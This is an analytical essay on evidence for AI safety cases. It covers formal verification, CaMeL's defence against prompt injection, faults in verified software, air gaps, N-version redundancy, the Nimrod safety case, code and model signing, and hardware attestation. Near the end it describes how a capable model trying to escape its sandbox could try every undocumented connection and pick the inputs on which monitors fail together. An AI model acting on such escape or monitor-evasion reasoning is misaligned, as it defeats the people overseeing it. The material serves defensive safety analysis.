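Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather work out the threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues had already replied to a similar objection by arguing that any safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This seems right, but explicit beliefs can still be false, and the reply doesn't show that anyone can build an adequate world model for a general-purpose AI.

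In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson uses the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars as an example. Engineers formally verified that bugs would not cause the onboard software to fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%. Dickson adds that no engineered system in the physical world has guarantees as strong as those the programme's advocates want.

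*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a world model needs to be accurate but not exact. A model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and a proof can use that prediction even if the actual temperature is unknown. If observations contradict the model, a monitor can switch the system to a more cautious backup. The reply also corrects Dickson on the programme's aim, which is to prove an upper bound on the probability of harm, not necessarily that the probability is zero. One of its examples is a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot that learned in simulation and beat most human opponents. However, the simulation had no certified limit on its error, so the example shows that a simplified model can be useful but not that it can support a guarantee.

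Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula that shows how accurate a world model would need to be to support a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an ε of 0.1%, that is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. To guarantee 1,000 steps with at most a one-in-a-million chance of failure, ε would have to be about one in a billion. No practical amount of testing could establish an error rate that low, so the bound would have to come from theory or very cautious modelling. One response is to verify the system for only a short period at a time and shut it down unless it passes verification again.

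Harm carried by content, such as images, text or DNA sequences, is the hardest to rule out by proof. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, and that a developer cannot know in advance where a chatbot's answer will end up. Dickson also argues that predicting whether an unfamiliar virus would harm people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. A reader of Dickson's essay objected that the actual proposals were narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. That goal is more realistic, but the proof would not cover a harmful sequence that nobody had thought to list.

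The two sides are closer on this than they appear. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say it would be hard to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, because "harm" is vague and often depends on facts about the wider world. *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (ElBendary, 2026) proposes a design in which ordinary programs with fixed rules check structural properties, such as whether an agent followed the agreed procedure. Language models may judge whether content looks harmful, but they can only raise warnings. ElBendary argues that the design is correct but does not formally prove it. The language models' recall would still need to be measured, as with any other monitor.

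### CaMeL and the cost of a guarantee

A designer can turn some content problems into structural ones by writing rules about where data came from. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent reads. A list of approved tools offers limited protection, because an agent that is allowed to send email can be tricked into emailing confidential data. CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), addresses this by controlling how information flows. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the system labels each input with its origin and checks every use of a tool against a policy that takes the origin into account. The policy can therefore let the agent email some data but not other data. These checks take place outside the language model, so they do not require knowledge of how the model works internally.

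The guarantee depends on the software that tracks the labels. CaMeL writes the agent's plans in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that some features of Python hinder strong information-flow guarantees. It recommends a small, purpose-built language with simple conditions and limited loops. Such a language would reduce the trusted base for the same reason that a narrow action interface does.

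An agent that refuses every request satisfies any policy of this kind, so a security guarantee is hard to judge without knowing how much work the agent still gets done. Debenedetti and colleagues published their design guarantee together with measurements of how many tasks agents completed under it. Moon and Varshney report that Dafny took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds to check each part of their proof, but they don't report how many tasks an agent completes under their policy. Blocking too much useful work affects safety as well as convenience, because staff will be tempted to loosen the policy or grant exceptions, and the guarantee will then cover only what the looser policy forbids.

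### What testers have found in verified software

Testers have already looked for faults in verified software. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, generated random programs to test compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor. One of the compilers, CompCert, was largely formally verified. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports roughly 106 million test runs of the compression program that AI agents wrote. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, studied two cryptographic libraries.

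| Study | Faults in unproved code and tools | Faults in specifications, models or proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues (CompCert only) | 6 | 2 |
| Fonseca and colleagues | 14 | 2 |
| *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* | 2 | 0 |
| Kobeissi | 9 | 4 |

The CompCert row leaves out a handful of crashes. In the first three studies, testers searched hard for faults in the code that the proofs covered and found none. Yang and colleagues designed their test generator to target the middle stages of a compiler, where it found faults in every other compiler they tested. It found none in CompCert's middle stages after about six years of processor time. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on their study and searched specifically for errors in the verified protocols. They counted 12 protocol faults in a year of bug reports for four unverified systems, but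 caution against comparing the totals directly because those systems were larger and had many more users.

Eleven of the 16 faults they did find were in the small amount of code where verified and unverified parts met, three were in the verification tools and two were in specifications. In one of the eleven, a server crashed because its interface code did not handle client requests that arrived in more than one piece. HACL*, an older cryptographic library, shows a similar pattern. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, reports two errors in its specifications over nine years. Users more often found faults in a set of unverified connecting files, which made up 1,800 lines, or about 1% of the generated code.

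The faults in verification tools are particularly relevant to Moon and Varshney's proof, which also uses Dafny and follows the method of IronFleet, one of the three systems Fonseca and colleagues studied. If IronFleet's underlying prover crashed, the build tool reported that the program had passed, even if the program asserted something false. The developers have since fixed this. Fonseca and colleagues recommend giving the verification tools cases that should fail and checking that the tools reject them. This implementation check takes little effort compared with writing a proof.

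In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that the proof assistant Lean had accepted. The proof was invalid because it exploited a function whose compiled version behaved differently from its mathematical definition. It used an option that requires trusting Lean's compiler as well as its core checker, and the core checker was not at fault. The extra assumption appeared in the list of assumptions that Lean can print for any proof, so a careful reviewer could have found it. A safety case that cites a formal proof should include this list.

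Specifications are harder to check, because there is often nothing more authoritative to compare them with. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to remove its protection against carrying out the same request twice, and it still passed verification. The developers replied that they had never meant the specification to cover duplicate requests. Bhargavan, whose company develops one of the libraries that Kobeissi studied, wrote in February 2026 that nobody had yet found a bug in its verified code. Kobeissi's paper, last revised in June, reports four faults in verified specification and proof code, including an incorrect specification of multiplication that undermined the proofs built on it. Verified code may therefore have no known faults even when its specification does.

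Amazon's developers planned for these gaps when they built Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what in an application. They proved properties of a model of about 1,700 lines, such as that Cedar denies any request that no rule permits (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024, *How We Built Cedar*). They wrote the production software separately, in about 15,700 lines, and ran daily tests that gave both versions millions of random inputs and compared the answers. They found four faults while working on the proofs and 21 more through testing. Of those 21, ten were disagreements between the production software and the model, eight were in code that reads or formats rules, and three allowed errors in rules that had already passed Cedar's own checks. Moon and Varshney avoid much of the risk of disagreement between model and software by generating their Python code directly from the verified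 Dafny code, but the compiler and the unverified code around it still need this kind of testing.

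## Field studies of air gaps, redundancy and safety paperwork

Few structural claims are ever proved. Most rest on a drawing, a specification or the builder's word, and they stay in the safety case until someone checks the system itself. Older industries have had more time than AI developers to make such checks. Investigators in those industries have counted the connections into industrial control networks, tested whether separately written programs fail independently, and worked out how a dangerous aircraft was declared safe in its safety case.

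### Connections across the gap

A power station or factory usually has a control network, which runs the machinery, and a business network for tasks such as email and billing. If the two are not connected, someone who breaks into the office computers cannot reach the machinery over the network. In May 2011 Sean McGurk, who directed a cybersecurity centre at the US Department of Homeland Security, told a congressional hearing that assessors had never found the two networks fully separated in hundreds of vulnerability assessments at private companies. There were 11 direct connections on average, and up to 250 in extreme cases, according to the hearing transcript, the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Cybersecurity* (2011).

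These companies were not a random sample, because the department's teams assessed only companies that had asked for it, sometimes after an intrusion. The teams had done 75 assessments in the past year, and their clients ranged from a firm with seven employees to some of the largest in the country. Companies that have just had an intrusion may have more connections than most, while those that volunteer for inspection may be more careful than most, so it is hard to say which way the selection biases the average. Selection is less able to explain why the teams found no separated networks at all. If "hundreds" means at least 200, and the sample had been random, the rule of three would put the share of separated networks below about 1.5%. Even a skewed sample would probably have included a few if they were common.

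McGurk gave the figures in a spoken answer and did not define a direct connection, so a link through a well-configured firewall may count the same as an unprotected one. McGurk also did not say how many of the companies had believed their networks were separate, so the testimony shows that separation was rare but not how often a claim of separation is false. The testimony is also fifteen years old. It is a good reason to inspect a network described as isolated, but a poor basis for estimating how many connections the inspection will find.

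Some of the equipment on these networks was 10, 20 or 30 years old. McGurk explained that operators could not simply add modern protections to it, so they had to enclose it in a secure environment or find another way to reduce the risk of running it on a connected network.

In a 2013 column in Communications of the ACM, the control engineer Eric Byres described how the connections come about. Suppose a plant unplugs the cable between its two networks. It then receives new control logic from a consultant to fix a costly design flaw, an urgent update for the program that displays the manuals, and an improved recipe from its own laboratory. Someone has to get these files to the machines, and will probably use a USB drive or a laptop. The Stuxnet worm, which attacked industrial controllers, spread on USB drives, and the Slammer worm got into some control systems through serial lines and modems.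 Byres concluded that the air gap is a myth, and that cutting the network connection creates new routes that are harder to manage.

This argument raises two of the questions that applied to "no internet access": whether the cable is really unplugged (implementation) and whether unplugging it keeps out harmful files (scope). It may not keep them out, even at a plant with a perfect air gap. Manufacturers seem to have accepted this. Siemens suggested an air gap in a 2011 security advisory and withdrew the suggestion a few months later, and Byres challenged readers to find a major manufacturer whose engineering guides recommended one.

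Byres had a commercial interest in the subject as chief technology officer of Tofino Security, which sold protection for industrial networks. The conclusion also goes further than the evidence. Byres allowed that reactor controls in nuclear plants might have true air gaps. An attacker who has to wait for an employee to carry a file inside is worse off than one with a live connection, so an air gap with known exceptions can still be worth having, though it doesn't support the claim that nothing gets across.

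More worryingly, Byres said in a 2013 conference talk, summarised in Automation World's *Unicorns & Air Gaps* (2013), that manufacturers used the air gap to excuse flaws in their products and that managers used it to justify weak policies. People who believe nothing can cross the gap see no reason to spend money on what lies behind it. A false structural claim can therefore do more damage than no claim, because it leads people to drop the other safeguards.

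### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Redundancy means giving the same job to several components so that the system survives the failure of one. In N-version programming, the software form of redundancy, several people or teams independently write the same program from the same specification. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The structural claim is that programmers who work separately make different mistakes, so two versions will seldom be wrong about the same input.

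In the mid-1980s, Knight and Leveson statistically tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out the faults that the versions shared. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. They estimated that a million inputs corresponded to about twenty years of real use.

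Taken singly, the programs were very good. Six never failed, the average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000, and the worst program failed on just under 1% of inputs. To see how often two or more should have failed together, let pᵢ be the failure rate of version i. If failures are independent, the chance that no version fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇),

the chance that exactly one fails is

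P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)],

and the chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the measured failure rates, this comes to about 126 inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, ten times as many. On two inputs, eight of the 27 versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, which required a test statistic of 2.33. Theirs was 100.5.

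About half of the faults involved two or more programs. The programmers made the same mistakes because the same parts of the problem were hard, not because they had copied from one another. Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved both universities, which are some 3,000 miles apart. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees.

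Voting still helped. A later paper by the same pair compares average failure rates in several experiments, three of which allow a comparison between one version and three that vote.

| Experiment | Versions | Test inputs | One version fails | Three voting versions fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 1,000,000 | 0.07% | 0.004% |
| NASA and four universities | 20 | 921,000 | 0.6% | 0.02% |
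| John Kelly, UCLA | 18 | 100 | 27% | 20% |

In the first experiment, voting cut the failure rate by a factor of nearly 20. If the versions had failed independently, three voting versions with the measured failure rates would have failed about once in a million inputs, a reduction of more than 600-fold. Multiplying the individual rates would therefore have overstated the benefit of redundancy by a factor of more than thirty. The shortfall appears to have been smaller in the NASA experiment. Kelly's inputs may have been unusually difficult, which would help to explain both high figures in the last row.

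The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a "casual programming process" and not the real method. They objected to the student programmers, the 200 acceptance tests and the small problem, which had a six-page specification. A UCLA study with six versions in six languages used a 64-page specification, and its researchers found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance.

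After nearly five years, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered the critics point by point. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than any in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates, and that a long specification dictating the algorithms reduces diversity because it leaves programmers less room to differ. Their most important answer was that counting identical faults, as the critics had done, could not settle whether failures were independent. A voting system fails when several versions are wrong about the same input, whether or not their faults look alike, and many of the coincident failures came from faults that seemed unrelated. Knight and Leveson found no sign that the UCLA researchers had tested whether failures were independent.

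The NASA experiment did test independence. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* starts from the observation that hardware wears out more or less at random, but design faults may not behave the same way. According to Knight and Leveson, the experiment's programmers used methods similar to those of the UCLA study, Kelly was one of the researchers, and the researchers also rejected independence. This strongly supports Knight and Leveson's own rejection of it. But Cai, Lyu, who had been one of the original critics, and Vouk (2005) still described the correlation of faults as debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

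Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one program they had studied, though people on both sides sometimes overstate it. They advised holding off on N-version programming in critical systems where the reliability calculation assumed independence, but they did not oppose all use of it. The same advice would apply to a safety case in which the author multiplies the miss rates of several AI monitors without counting how often they miss the same thing.

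### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded soon after refuelling in the air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The UK Ministry of Defence had recently bought a safety case for the aircraft.

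The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to a passage from the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had prepared the safety case between 2001 and 2005 at a cost of more than £400,000. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, which reprints the review's summary, describes a widespread assumption among those involved that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This assumption came before the safety analysis, which became a matter of collecting documents that agreed with it. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* highlights Haddon-Cave's description of this work as archaeology. The analysts dug up old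 design data to demonstrate that the aircraft was safe, and did not look for places where it might not be.

Both kinds of evidence were flawed here. The design documents supported structural claims about the aircraft as it was originally designed. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a lecture to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) complained that safety cases for old military aircraft routinely took this "as designed" view and ignored deterioration. The 30-year record was behavioural evidence, but it came largely from younger aircraft that flew less demanding missions. The Nimrods were by now well past their planned retirement, and the air force had been using them much more heavily since the late 1990s. The record was also a count of crashes, when a count of fuel leaks would have revealed the hazard. Leaks had occurred since the 1970s without causing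 a disaster, and people had come to accept them as normal.

*XV230 Chapter 13*, from the full review, refers to a lack of leak trend monitoring and of analysis of past failures in the hot-air ducts. Either check might have contradicted the assumption. The safety case itself did not address the absence of fire suppression in a bay that contained both fuel and very hot pipes. Its authors did not involve the engineers and crews at the Nimrods' home base, few of whom knew the document existed. Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the ministry's project team, later told the inquest that mistakes in the hazard assessment had led to a missed chance to identify the fault, as Army Technology reported. He called the placing of fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe a "fundamental design flaw".

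The safety case did list the fatal hazard, as number H73, but its status was still "Open" and "Unclassified" when the document was finished. About 40% of the hazards had not been properly closed. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems deliberately kept the scale of this from its customer at the handover meetings and gave the impression that the work was complete. The customer signed off the safety case during a slide presentation, relying on its conclusion and on the manufacturer's assurances.

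Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, had warned of a very similar trap in a 2008 article that Haddon-Cave recommends. An author writes in a diagram that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated and refers the reader to the hazard log, but the log is less clear-cut. Audits often miss the discrepancy. Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector who told an earlier inquiry, into the Ladbroke Grove train crash, that auditors "have tended to chase paper trails" and do not check what is happening on the ground.

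### Checks that could not have failed

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, call the wider problem probative blindness, which occurs when a safety activity provides unwarranted assurance. They find it in both historical accidents and everyday safety work. A typical case is a review or test that would have had the same result whether or not the system was dangerous.

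Bayes' rule shows why such an activity is worthless as evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an aircraft has a serious hazard, and that a review always passes a safe aircraft. If the review also passes 95% of dangerous ones, a pass lowers the chance of a hazard from 10% to about 9.5%. If it passes only 20% of dangerous ones, a pass lowers it to about 2.2%. The two reviews might cost the same, produce reports of the same length and reassure readers equally. To tell them apart, someone has to ask what the reviewers would have reported if the hazard had been present. A software example is the verification tool that reported a pass when its prover had crashed.

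Leveson made a related criticism of safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and discount evidence that it is not, a confirmation bias that does not require dishonesty. Leveson proposed that analysts instead try to show how the system could be unsafe. The Nimrod safety case fits the criticism closely. Haddon-Cave describes military safety cases as "self-fulfilling prophesies" and adds that diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation can have the same fault, since the author starts by writing the conclusion to be proved at the top.

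Even so, Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases and called them invaluable when used properly. Kelly (2011) points out in *Safety Cases* that without one, evidence is often scattered, the arguments connecting it to a conclusion may remain implicit, and developers know more about their products than regulators do. This makes it hard for an outsider to judge whether anything is missing. A safety case obliges the developer to set out assumptions and judgements that would otherwise go unstated, so that others can challenge them.

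The same dispute has arisen over AI. Feakins and colleagues discuss an objection by the AI safety researcher Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks, from the start of development to the end of a system's life. They think "paper safety" results from safety cases done badly, and they fear that current AI safety cases could lead to it too.

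This reply is reasonable but a little too convenient, because supporters can always say that a safety case that failed was a bad one. Habli and colleagues also admit that there is little robust evidence for the method. Critics can point out that the Nimrod safety case reached the conclusion everyone expected, whatever the hazard log contained. Defenders can answer that the log listed H73 as open, and that a customer who had asked how many hazards remained open would have learned what was wrong with the document. It seems that a safety case can record a gap quite well, but that someone other than its author has to have the job of looking for it.

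Haddon-Cave recommended calling the documents "risk cases", to remind readers that they are about managing risk and not assuming safety, but the name has not been widely adopted. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence reviewed the idea and rejected it. The military's current manual for aircraft, *MASSC Issue 3*, keeps the safety case and includes a chapter on its common pitfalls, with the Nimrod as an example. Advice from Kelly and a York colleague, John McDermid, may be more useful. They suggested that an author should argue that the risks are controlled, not that the system is safe, and should say where work remains.

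### What changes when the system can search

Much of this also applies to AI. Engineers who run a model in a sandbox need ways to bring in software packages, test data and urgent fixes, just as factory engineers do. They are also likely to change the configuration more often, so a count of connections that stayed roughly right for a year at a power station might be wrong within a week at an AI laboratory.

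The findings on redundancy have become more relevant. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting again with many versions of the same program, because language models have made them cheap to write. Knight and Leveson's programmers were students at two universities who worked separately, yet their programs failed together ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. Programs written by a single model all come from the same training, so there is less reason to expect their faults to differ. If the model also writes the tests, it may miss the same faults again, as Knight and Leveson suspected human testers do.

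The AI counterpart of "safe anyway" is a model that has been in use for months without a serious incident. That record is evidence of safety, but only under conditions like those in which the model has been used, and it is weaker evidence if nobody was recording the equivalent of fuel leaks, such as blocked attempts to exceed permissions.

The main difference from an aircraft is that a capable model could search for gaps in its own safeguards. Whether leaking fuel reaches a hot pipe depends on chance and on the condition of the aircraft, so it makes sense to ask how often that will happen. A model that was trying to get out could try one route after another. Suppose a network has 11 undocumented connections, each with a 5% chance of being open to misuse. A stray program that reaches one of them at random has a 5% chance of getting through. A model that finds and tries all 11 has a 43% chance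 if the weaknesses are unrelated, but nearer 5% if one faulty setting governs them all, because all 11 are then open or closed together. Shared causes therefore do less harm when there are parallel escape routes than when there are layers of defence.

Two or more of the 27 programs failed together on about 1 in 800 inputs, but a model that could choose the inputs could concentrate on the ones that cause joint failures. Not every model may search for such inputs, and behavioural evidence is needed to show how strongly a given model tends to do so. But a safety argument that uses a failure rate from an older industry also adopts the assumption that nothing is trying to make the system fail.

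The air-gap findings are closest to the AI case in this respect, because industrial networks do have intelligent enemies. But the worms that Byres described had to get in from outside, whereas a model in a sandbox starts inside. An AI laboratory therefore has to inspect what employees carry out of the building as well as what they bring in.

AI developers can also test their safety process in a way the Nimrod engineers could not, since nobody could spill fuel onto a hot pipe in flight to see whether the process would catch it. A laboratory can deliberately leave a harmless connection open in a test copy of its sandbox and see whether reviewers find it without being told. If they find it in only three of twenty trials, the laboratory learns, without an accident, that a clean report from those reviewers is weak evidence that the sandbox is closed.

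## What a signature shows about software and about a model

Anyone who carries a file into a closed laboratory needs to know where it came from and whether someone has altered it. A digital signature can establish both, and the mathematics behind it is very dependable, so it is good evidence for a structural claim about the file's history. It gives almost no information about what the file will do when it runs, which is easy to forget when the file is an AI model.

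### How signing works

1. The publisher generates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key.
2. The publisher computes the file's fingerprint, or hash, which is a short string calculated from the whole file. Changing a single character of the file changes the fingerprint, and with a sound method nobody can feasibly construct a second file that has the same one.
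3. The publisher uses the private key to turn the fingerprint into a signature, and sends the signature out with the file.
4. The recipient computes the fingerprint of the file that arrived and uses the public key to check that the signature matches it.

If the check succeeds, the file is identical to the one that was signed, and whoever signed it had access to the private key. The recipient still has to know whose key it is. For most commercial software, a company called a certificate authority checks the publisher's identity and issues a certificate that links the publisher's name to the public key. If the authority later learns that someone has stolen the private key, it can revoke the certificate.

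So the statement "this company published this file" has its own trusted base. It holds only if the authority checked properly, the company kept its key secret, the recipient's software performs step 4 and the fingerprint method is sound. The Flame malware of 2012 passed as a Windows update because its makers had exploited a weakness in MD5, an older fingerprint method.

### Malware with valid signatures

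Kim, Kwon and Dumitras (2017), in *Certified Malware*, measured how these conditions fail in practice. They started with about 70 million files that Symantec's antivirus software had flagged on customers' computers. About one in 67 was signed. Removing adware and files with incomplete records left 153,853 signed files. They looked these up in VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus products, and counted a file as malware if at least 20 products flagged it and few of those described it as merely unwanted.

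This left 325 pieces of signed malware. The signatures on 136 were malformed, but the other 189 were correctly signed, using 111 different certificates. To find out how the malware makers got these certificates, Kim and colleagues looked at what else each one had signed. A certificate that had signed both ordinary programs and malware probably belonged to a real company whose key someone had stolen, and 72 were of this kind. Certificate authorities had issued another 27 to impostors or shell companies. Three belonged to developers whose machines were infected, so that they signed malware without knowing it, and the remaining nine are unexplained.

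The cryptography worked correctly in all 189 cases, but the people using it were careless. One publisher told the researchers that all its developers had access to the machines that stored its signing keys.

Fixing such a failure afterwards is difficult. Authorities had revoked only 27 of the 111 certificates, and 109 of the 189 files still passed verification when the study appeared. Certificate expiry does not help much, because a signature with a trusted timestamp stays valid afterwards. An authority that revokes a certificate also has to choose the date from which the revocation applies. If the date is too early, the company's genuine software stops verifying, and if it is too late, some of the malware still passes.

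Kim and colleagues took five known pieces of ransomware and attached signatures that did not match them. These malformed signatures should have been harmless, since they fail step 4, but 34 antivirus products then missed at least one version of a program they had caught before. The design was sound, but those products did not implement it properly, and only a test with a bad signature could have shown this.

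The problem persists. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, collected 1.3 million pieces of signed malware. Most had invalid signatures, but about 228,000 carried signatures made with certificates from public authorities, and 91,346 of those still passed Microsoft's verification tool. Authorities had revoked 17.6% of the certificates involved, a lower share than in 2017. Both teams' findings show that a program with a valid signature can still be malware. Because both teams began with files already known or suspected to be malicious, their figures don't measure how likely that is, and the likelihood may well be low.

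### SolarWinds and build provenance

The infection of the developer machines resembled, on a smaller scale, the attack on SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software manages computer networks. *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021), by GAO, the US government's audit office, attributes that attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service. From February 2020, the intruders hid malicious code in a file that SolarWinds then included in its software updates, and nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised version.

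CrowdStrike, one of the firms that investigated, reports in *SUNSPOT* that the intruders had placed a program on SolarWinds' build server, the machine that turns source code into the finished product. The program replaced one source file during the build and restored the original afterwards. Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate, the compromised DLL file that started a sophisticated cyberattack* notes that SolarWinds would have signed the software at the end of the build, so the company's own signature covered the malicious code.

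A customer who verified the update would have correctly found that SolarWinds had produced the file and that nobody had changed it since. The signature also helped the intruders because, as Microsoft notes, it made it easier for their code to perform privileged actions and avoid notice.

One defence is for an outsider to rebuild the software from its source on a clean machine and compare the fingerprints of the two builds. If the source was clean and the builds normally match, a difference points to tampering. This works only if building the same source twice gives exactly the same file, which takes deliberate engineering. Liu and Tsai (2026) report in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that Debian, a version of Linux, has achieved this for over 96% of its packages after a decade of work.

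Build provenance, a simpler measure, is a signed record of which source code and which automated process produced a file. If users check the record, it would expose an attacker who built malware elsewhere and signed it with a stolen key. Stolen keys were the most common problem in the 2017 study. Provenance does not help against an attacker who has broken into the build process, as two attacks in 2026 showed.

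In May, attackers published 84 malicious packages under the name of TanStack, a project that makes tools for web developers. SLSA (2026), the project that maintains a leading standard for provenance, found that the packages' provenance records pointed to the correct source repository and build process. Kurmi (2026), whose firm StepSecurity detected the attack, adds that the records satisfied the standard's Build Level 3. In June, attackers used a Red Hat employee's account to get at least 32 malicious packages built and published, bypassing code review. Security researchers at Unit 42 observed that the provenance was accurate, since Red Hat's systems had built the packages.

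In a safety case, provenance supports the claim that a particular process made a particular file. An AI laboratory that cites provenance for its sandbox software needs separate evidence that nobody can put unreviewed code into that process.

### Signed models and compressed copies

A model consists of several files, including the weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the settings for running it. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a standard way to sign them together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signer lists the fingerprint of every file and signs the whole list, so replacing any file makes verification fail. A laboratory can use this to support the claim that it loaded the weights the publisher released. The standard also accepts keys that no certificate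 authority has checked, so the safety case should state whose key it was and how the laboratory obtained it.

Adoption of model signing has begun but is uneven. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its online catalogue since March 2025, and describes it as the first major model hub to offer signing. The text limits the benefit to origin and integrity, but a caption states that if verification succeeds, "the model is trusted". A safety case that moved from origin and integrity to trust without comment would be making a broader claim than the signature supports.

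Many people also run a different file from the one the developer signed. To fit a model onto an ordinary computer, someone (usually a third party) quantizes it, storing its weights at lower precision. The original signature doesn't cover the quantized copy. The third party can sign the copy, but as Liu and Tsai point out, that proves only who made it, and a dishonest party could also validly sign a copy with something harmful added.

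The remedy is again to repeat the process and compare the results. In August 2026 Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded repositories of compressed models in one popular format. Of the 198 with suitable files, none recorded the full software and hardware settings used for the compression, so nobody could repeat it from the records alone. Many of the files are still reproducible in principle. In a trial of eight files from four repositories that had published most of the necessary information, only one could be reproduced from that information. With two missing details supplied, seven of the eight matched exactly on one common type of processor. Better record-keeping would therefore make many more files reproducible with little effort. It would not help if the original weights were malicious, because compression done without tampering would still carry the problem over.

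### Checking which model is running

A model signature covers files in storage. Customers who use a model over the internet never see those files, so they rely on the provider to tell them which model answered. In a draft submitted to an internet standards body, Sharif notes that no production system signs each answer in a way that ties it to a model version and its training data.

Hardware attestation could fill part of this gap. Some processors can run software in a sealed area called a trusted execution environment. The hardware computes and signs a fingerprint of what it has loaded, and an outsider can compare it with the fingerprint of the model the developer tested. In a safety case, this would be an implementation check, showing that the approved model is the one running. The trusted base would include the processor and the company that made it.

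Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business offered this feature through the services customers use to reach models, although Google and Amazon sell the underlying technology and NVIDIA documents it for its AI chips. Ansari attributes the absence to product decisions and estimates that companies could comply within two or three years if a regulator required the feature. But the protection would have limits. Ansari examined twenty ways of overseeing AI models in use, including attestation, and rated none adequate against a highly capable state that was running the model itself and wanted to cheat.

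Test results have the same weakness. Three of the four companies provided tools for evaluating models, but none of them signed the results. A reader of a safety case therefore usually has to trust the developer about which model was tested as well as which model is in service.

### Why a signed model still needs testing

A careful publisher of ordinary software can at least read the code before signing it. The SolarWinds backdoor was almost 4,000 lines long, and an engineer who looked in the right file during the build could have found it. Nobody can read a model's weights this way, so an honest developer with well-protected keys can unknowingly sign a model that has a harmful tendency. The signer's good character is therefore a much weaker reason to trust a model than to trust ordinary software.

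Knowing where the model came from does not solve this. OpenSSF plans to let signers include details of the training data, which would help investigators trace a problem. But *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) found that training data can pass safety screening and still produce a misaligned model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which even harmless or unrelated data produced one.

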